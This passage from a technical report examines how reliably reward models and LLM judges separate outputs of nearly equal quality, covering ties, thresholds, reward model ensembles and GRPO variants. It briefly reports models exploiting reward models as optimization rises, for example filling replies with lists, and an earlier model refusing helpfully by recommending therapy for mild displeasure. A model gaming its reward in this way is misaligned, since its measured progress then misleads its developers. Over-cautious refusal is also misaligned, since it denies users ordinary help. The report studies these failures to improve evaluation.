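Zhang and colleagues also measured how accurately LLM judges compare good outputs, using GPT-4.1's preferences as the correct answers. The judges used checklists that gave each output points for meeting criteria written for the prompt. They picked the preferred response in 66% to 70% of pairs from a weaker model, but in only 40% to 49% of pairs from a stronger one.

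Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, which may explain why the second range is lower than guessing would score. A checklist that tied in a third of pairs and was right in 60% of the others would score 40%. If people saw no difference between the outputs in some of the tied pairs, a tie would be the right answer for those pairs.

In long training runs on health and finance questions, models trained with simple checklists improved early and then declined rapidly. Checklists that better distinguished good answers delayed the decline. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the outputs. Scores also fell on benchmarks with criteria from experts, so the decline is less likely to reflect only GPT-4.1's preferences.

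*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tested whether a judge could repeat its choice among similar outputs. A Gemini model converted images of tables into HTML, the code used for web pages. The same model then scored each result from 0 to 100, listed its errors and revised it, until there were eight versions. An automatic measure compared every version with a reference table on a scale from 0 to 1.

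For 39 tables, the judge scored all eight versions three times. It gave the top score to exactly the same versions each time for only 16 tables, or 41%.

This figure overstates how often the judge would choose a different table, because many versions were exact copies. If one of two identical versions gets a lower score the second time, the set of winners changes, even though the best table may stay the same. Kim also had the judge pick a winner through pairwise comparisons, repeated four times. The judge chose the same version number every time for 20.5% of tables, but exactly the same HTML for 79.5%.

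The scores were still of little use for choosing between versions:

| Change from the first version | Financial tables | Tables from varied documents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight versions | +0.019 | +0.026 |
| Judge's choice | −0.006 to −0.018 | +0.005 to +0.007 |
| Last version | −0.020 | +0.002 |

The ranges depend on which version is picked when several tie for the top score. For financial tables, keeping the first version was better than choosing by the judge's score.

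The judge's comments don't explain why financial tables got worse, because the average decline on 99 of them was the same when the model revised its work without the comments. No one checked whether people would object to the changes. In one example, a revision turned a section label in the first column into a heading across the whole table. This lowered the automatic score because the reference used a different convention, but a reader might consider the two tables equally good.

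### What people saw when they compared versions

When people compare a model before, during and after optimization, they may see an improvement, no change, or a decline.

Most of the available comparisons show that people rate outputs higher as the score is pushed up, at least at first. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people chose between model summaries and human-written ones. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times as large without this training 43% of the time. Optimization had also made the summaries longer, and adjusting for length lowered people's preference for the trained models' summaries by about 5 points. After the adjustment, people still preferred a larger trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

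In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a 52-billion-parameter model saved during training. The crowdworkers found later snapshots much more helpful than the initial one, but their preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions.

The researchers also trained separate reward models on two halves of the preference data, then optimized against the first and used the second as a check. Their scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores, so part of the score gain was specific to the first model. The researchers acknowledge that this test can't detect errors that both halves of the data produce.

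Even when training makes a model clearly better overall, people can still see no difference in quality on many prompts. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared a model's responses from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. One of them preferred the trained model's response on 77 of 150 prompts, preferred the original on 15 and called a tie on the other 58 (39%).

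People may also see no difference between language models trained with quite different reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used nine reward models to train copies of the same Llama model with DPO, then ranked the resulting models by human votes. A reward model with 20 billion parameters produced a language model rated 1,173, and one with 340 billion parameters produced one rated 1,172. On this scale, a one-point difference predicts that 50.1% of people would prefer the higher-rated model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters led to a rating of 1,204, an advantage that is statistically clear but corresponds to only a 54/46 preference.

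As outputs improve, it also becomes harder for a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested a reward model on three sets of increasingly good responses, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 70% and then 67%. As with the Infinity-Chat correlations, this could be only because the responses in each pair were closer in quality. An accuracy of 67% still means that people's choices were far from random.

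*Learning to summarize from human feedback* shows the clearest decline. The researchers trained several models against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and people compared each model's summaries with the same human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually human preference fell as predicted preference rose. Gao and colleagues' curves show the same pattern, but here people provided the gold score.

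The decline came after heavy optimization. The researchers published sample summaries from a model at a KL distance of 250, which is 2,500 times the largest distance in PACE's main tests. Typical training in the Anthropic study stayed below 100. KL distances depend on the method, so we can't tell from these figures how close another model is to a decline. Both studies are several years old, and newer reward models may fail after more optimization or in other ways.

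People can notice that responses to one kind of prompt have become worse even when the average score looks fine. Earlier in the Anthropic project, many models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

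Comparing each new version of a model with the previous one can catch a sudden decline in quality but easily miss a gradual one. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers tracked successive versions with reward models and had people evaluate only the major ones. To check that the model hadn't become worse, they also included outputs from both the new and the previous version in the next round of human comparisons. If 52% of people preferred the previous version after each of ten updates, detecting the decline at any one step would take thousands of votes. But 69% would prefer the original model to the tenth update, and comparing those two directly would reveal the decline with only about 54 votes.

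## Which methods keep meaningless gaps out of training and evaluation?

A standard reward model can't learn that two outputs are equally good, because its loss requires a labeled winner for every pair. Developers can train it on ties, treat small score gaps as ties afterward, check those gaps with other evaluators, or limit how strongly they affect training.

### Learning from ties

Developers often discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before preference training. This keeps near-random labels out of the data, but it also leaves the model no examples of two equally good outputs to learn from.

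Two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model make a tie a third possible verdict. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that raters can't perceive differences below some threshold:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(−gap))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(gap))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay as Bradley and Terry had it, which leads to

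P(tie) = 2ν / (exp(gap/2) + exp(−gap/2) + 2ν)

In both models, ν (nu) sets how readily raters call ties. Chen and colleagues chose ν = 3 for the first and ν = 1 for the second, so that equal outputs tie half the time:

| Gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1.10 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 40%, 46%, 13% |
| 2.20 | 75%, 21%, 4% | 56%, 38%, 6% |

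With these settings, the band of indifference, where a tie is the most likely verdict, covers gaps up to 0.85 in the Rao-Kupper model and up to 1.39 in Davidson's. The Rao-Kupper model has no such band when ν is below 2, that is, when raters call a tie on fewer than a third of equal pairs.

During training, a tie label pulls the scores of two outputs together, while a forced choice between equal outputs pushes them apart. The error from a forced choice cancels only if similar pairs get the opposite label often enough. Both models assume that ties are most common when the gap is small. Lee found this pattern in Chatbot Arena votes, where the correlation between two chatbots' tie rate and the winner's margin was −0.575.

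Chen and colleagues tested both models in DPO, with translations from a 7-billion-parameter model. For each sentence they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic translation metric. The highest-scored and lowest-scored translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. On new pairs, the gaps implied by the trained models looked like this:

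| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Average gap on clear pairs | SD of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, tied pairs added with a winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, tied pairs added as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Discarding ties and training only on clear pairs left the model with strong preferences between translations with nearly equal scores. Training on ties made it indifferent between them, but it then missed more of the clear differences. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered the quality of translations and summaries, whereas the two tie-aware versions matched DPO trained only on clear pairs, at a smaller KL distance. No people took part, so "tied" means only that automatic scores were nearly equal. The translation experiments used BLEURT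 both to identify ties and to measure final quality.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, studied raters who see a tie but have to choose anyway. If these raters flip a coin, a reward gap of 1.10 with the tie parameter ν set to 3 gives the better output 70% of the votes, and a standard reward model learns a gap of 0.85. Liu and colleagues call this a bias and correct for it, although 0.85 is the right gap for predicting forced choices. Their correction leaves a gap of zero unchanged, so it doesn't help with equal outputs.

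They also had two LLMs look for ties in HH-RLHF. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553. The advantage of tie-aware DPO over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data and was clear when the data contained only ties. DPO starts with an implied gap of zero on every pair, so tie-aware training on ties alone should leave the model unchanged. The ties-only comparison then shows that learning nothing was better than learning from the original labels on these pairs, which suggests that those labels did harm.

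Later work on video generation has adopted the same approach. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) found that a standard reward model gave many tied pairs sizeable score gaps. Both that paper and *Reward Lightning* (2026) use the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 5, which gives two equally scored outputs a two-thirds chance of a tie. Neither paper bases this value on how often raters call ties.

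Tie labels can also be wrong. For *SoliReward* (2025), annotators labeled videos one at a time for faults such as deformed bodies. Two faulty videos need not be equally bad, and adding 150,000 pairs of faulty videos as ties lowered both the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the videos it was used to improve. Chatbot Arena avoids some of this confusion with a separate option for "both bad". *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) models that verdict by comparing both chatbots with an imaginary bad one, and lets the tendency to tie vary by prompt. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) lets that tendency vary by pair of chatbots instead.

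Tie-aware training requires almost no extra computation. It does need raters who can mark two outputs as tied, and the trained model will reflect their threshold for how large a difference is worth reporting.

### Choosing a tie threshold

Developers can also keep the reward model unchanged and count any score gap below a threshold as a tie. One way to set the threshold is to choose the value that brings the model's tie rate closest to the human rate. Hwang, Naik and colleagues did this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) for an LLM judge of long scientific reports. Five experts ranked reports in groups of three, with ties allowed, which gave 600 pairs with two verdicts each. With the chosen threshold, the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, while two experts agreed with each other on 55.0%.

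Matching the rate makes the comparison fairer, but it only gets the number of ties right. Suppose people tie on the 20% of pairs where their average preference is closest to even, and a threshold makes the evaluator tie on 20% as well. If both sets of gaps follow a normal distribution, the overlap depends on their correlation:

| Correlation between score gaps and people's preferences | Share of the evaluator's ties that people also call ties |
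|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 22% |
| 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 54% |

The best reward model on the Infinity-Chat pairs had a correlation of 0.40. If the threshold for calling a pair a tie had been set to match the tie rate, the model's ties would have been hardly more accurate than random ones.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, try every observed score gap as the threshold for calling a tie and keep the one that gives the highest agreement with human verdicts. A pair counts as correct if the evaluator ranks it as people do or calls a tie when they do. The method takes little extra work once the human verdicts exist.

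One test of this method used translation metrics, with error counts by expert translators as the human scores. On English-to-German translations, 53% of pairs had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. With its best threshold, which treated score gaps of up to 0.04 as ties, the top metric reached 60.5% agreement with the human scores. That was only about 7 points more than the 53.4% reached by a dummy metric that called every pair a tie.

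The best threshold for calling a tie depends on how often people call ties. For English to German, a threshold chosen on another year's data changed one metric's agreement by only about 2%. For Chinese to English, the threshold didn't transfer between years, probably because ties rose from 23% of pairs to 41%. In the earlier data, calling a tie almost never improved agreement. Calling a tie improves expected agreement only when a tie is more likely than either output winning, so where people seldom call ties, the best threshold will be near zero, however noisy the scores are. The best threshold therefore can't replace the smallest detectable gap, which depends on the evaluator's error.

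Thresholds also don't produce a consistent ranking, as Deutsch and colleagues note. With a threshold of 0.5, an output scoring 7.4 ties with outputs scoring 7.0 and 7.8, but those two don't tie with each other. As in Luce's coffee example, small differences can add up, so a developer who accepts every "tied" change could end up far from the starting score.

### What a score difference means to people

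A single threshold treats a gap just below it as nothing and a gap just above it as a real difference. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, instead estimate how often people agree with a difference of a given size. They used human evaluations of 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. For each size of difference, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences, calculated how often people preferred the higher-scored system, and fitted a smooth curve:

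| People agree with the ranking | Difference needed, BLEU | Difference needed, CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

BLEU counts word sequences shared with a human translation, while CometKiwi is a neural metric that works without one. The curves make score differences on the two metrics comparable. They also show persistent error, because a metric that often disagrees with people needs a larger score difference to reach the same level of agreement, or never reaches it.

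The conversion depends on whether the systems being compared are related. A gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with people about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. CometKiwi's agreement with people varied less between these two cases. Both scores are averages over many sentences, so these figures don't apply to a gap between two single outputs. Kocmi and colleagues tested few systems based on LLMs and no LLM judges.

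The same method could work for reward models. Developers would group pairs of outputs by score gap and record how often people prefer the higher-scored output in each group. If people prefer it only 53% of the time at gaps of around 1 point, developers shouldn't treat gaps of that size as important. Most of the effort would go into collecting human votes, since each group needs 1,000 votes for a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

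### Several evaluators and cautious scores

Scoring an output repeatedly with one LLM judge removes run-to-run noise and requires one more call per run, but repeated scoring doesn't help with a reward model. Separately trained reward models can reveal part of the persistent error, because a gap caused by one model's random seed will usually shrink or reverse in the others.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. In one example quoted by Liu and colleagues, a person asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses asked a similar question about what the person wanted. The gap between the two responses' scores averaged 0.003 across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 0.22. A single model would typically have shown a gap of almost 0.2, in an arbitrary direction.

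For another pair, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, the average gap was 0.0 and the standard deviation 0.36. But one response listed several themes and interpretations, while the other digressed into the hardships of poor families, so readers might well prefer the first. An average near zero shows that the reward models don't consistently score one response higher. A split vote among people would be stronger evidence that people find the two equivalent.

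Developers should compare the gaps rather than the separate scores, since each model can add its own constant to both outputs' scores. Suppose five reward models trained with different seeds give gaps of 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.1. The average is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.16. With only five models, the average would have to be about 0.44 to differ from zero at the 5% level, so this gap could easily come from the choice of seeds.

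This check requires training four more models and doing five times as much scoring. It also misses any error that all five models share. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a policy optimized against the average of five reward models still filled its replies with lists.

In pessimistic scoring, a developer subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the reward models, such as one standard deviation of their scores, from each output's average score. An output must then score well with most of the models to win. This protects against outputs that one model scores far too high, but it doesn't create ties. Between two equally good outputs, it favors the one whose scores vary less, which will often be the more conventional one.

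Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, get a similar penalty from a single reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical responses. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, and they subtract this prediction error from the score. They used the result to choose among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

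| Method | Grade-school math, peak → 512 answers | Harder math | BigBench-Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on grade-school math and added about as much computation as the reward model itself. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so its score gaps did more harm than good there.

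Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a wrong answer that also ignored the required format, and the penalty dropped it to 996th place. For another question, the penalty raised a correct answer in the familiar format from 976th place to first. Favoring that format helps when a program checks the final answer. For metaphors about time, a preference for typical responses would reduce variety, and the penalty would do little to reduce the score gap between two equally typical ones.

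### Changes to training

GRPO divides by the group's spread, which turns tiny gaps into full-sized updates. The simplest remedy is to skip the division, as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") does, so that the advantage is the score minus the group average. Scores of 7.02, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.98 then give advantages of 0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02, where GRPO would give 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Li and colleagues saw higher win rates without the division.

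The change requires no extra computation, but it shrinks some useful updates. One success among eight attempts at a hard problem gets an advantage of 0.88 instead of 2.65 (or 2.47 with the sample standard deviation). The size of the updates again depends on the reward model's units. The small gaps also remain, so a consistent bias of 0.02 can still build up over a long run.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, try to correct right-or-wrong rewards for known error rates. Developers first estimate how often the evaluator accepts wrong answers (f₊) and rejects right ones (f₋), then replace each reward with

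corrected reward = (reward − f₊) / (1 − f₊ − f₋)

On average, the corrected reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. One math reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, so the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.67 and a reward of 0 to −0.03. The researchers set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, to estimate these error rates.

With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on grade-school math from 52.5% to 59.2%. Other gains were smaller, at 2.3 to 4.5 points in math and 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming.

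These gains probably don't come from removing noise. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so subtracting f₊ from every reward has no effect, because the group average falls by the same amount. The correction then only multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1.70 in the example. This can't change which answers training favors, and it works like a larger update combined with a weaker KL penalty. In a test with artificial noise, the Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected rewards, more than the 65.7% it reached with perfect rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but more effective training settings would also explain the result.

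For ordinary GRPO, they also adjust the division by the group's spread, and accuracy rose by 2.7 and 2.8 points with two reward models. Their analysis implies that without this adjustment, the correction should not change the updates. Yet accuracy in runs without the adjustment differed from the uncorrected runs by −3.7 and +0.8 points, so differences between training runs may be as large as the reported gains.

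The method also treats errors as random flips. If an evaluator always rejects correct answers in an unusual notation, an average error rate doesn't show which rejections are wrong, and training will still discourage that notation.

A stronger KL penalty limits the effect of every gap, real or not. When Chen and colleagues trained with DPO on clear pairs, a stronger penalty suppressed arbitrary preferences more than useful ones. Dividing their implied gaps by β gives the change in log-odds between two translations. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduced the typical change on tied pairs from 132 to 7.9, about 17-fold, and the average change in favor of the better translation in clear pairs from 82 to 10, about 8-fold.

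### What a threshold costs

A threshold blocks noise and small real gains together. Suppose the error in an evaluator's gaps has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a developer ignores gaps below 1.0, which noise alone would exceed about 5% of the time:

| Pair | Without a threshold | With a threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | 50% A, 50% B | 2% A, 2% B, 95% tie |
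| People prefer A by 52/48 | 56% A, 44% B | 3% A, 2% B, 95% tie |
| People prefer A by 75/25 | 99% A, 1% B | 58% A, 42% tie |
| Equal outputs, but the evaluator always adds 1.2 to A | 99% A, 1% B | 66% A, 34% tie |

The threshold removes nearly all the arbitrary choices between equal outputs, but also most of the progress that 52/48 preferences could bring. It cuts the better output's lead over the worse one from about 13 wins per 100 pairs to about 2. Even a 75/25 preference often counts as a tie.

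The last row shows the more serious problem. The threshold removes most random gaps, but a persistent error of 1.2 exceeds it and usually gets through, so the remaining choices are more biased than before. Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove this error, and only a comparison with human votes or a sufficiently different evaluator can expose it.

The right threshold therefore depends on the consequences of a wrong choice. Someone choosing which of two models to release can use a high threshold and collect more votes if the result is a tie. In training, a low threshold or none may be better if the remaining error is mostly random and people regularly compare the current model with the original.

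### What to report with a score

Kocmi and colleagues advise researchers to report statistical significance together with the size of the difference and the estimated agreement with people, because a larger test set can make any difference significant, even one too small for people to notice. They also warn against evaluating a model with the metric used to train it.

Researchers who compare outputs by score should also state:

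- **The evaluator's error.** This means the smallest detectable gap and what it covers: repeated runs, retraining with other seeds, or a change of judge.
- **The human evidence.** Readers need the number of votes per pair, whether raters could call a tie, and the share of people who preferred the higher-scored output at gaps of the reported size.
- **The treatment of ties.** Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie against a winner counted as disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule. (The researchers describe the rule as half credit, but that could raise the figure to 77.5% at most, so they probably gave full credit.) Lee recalculated the Chatbot Arena margins with ties dropped, split evenly or counted against one side, which shows readers how much the choice matters.
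- **The threshold.** A report should give its value, the data used to set it, and the share of pairs that fall below it.
- **What was compared.** Hwang and colleagues' judge agreed with experts on 83.7% of pairs from two systems of very different quality, but on only 43.4% from the two best systems.
- **The training settings.** β means little without the spread of the reward model's scores, and readers also need to know whether training divided by each group's spread.

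A short report could read: "Version B scored 0.30 higher than version A on average over 500 prompts. Retraining the reward model changed this difference by up to 0.10. We collected 400 human votes on the same prompts, one per pair of outputs. Eighty were ties, and B won 54% of the rest, with a margin of error of 5 points." The score difference is larger than the change from retraining, but the votes don't yet show that people prefer version B.
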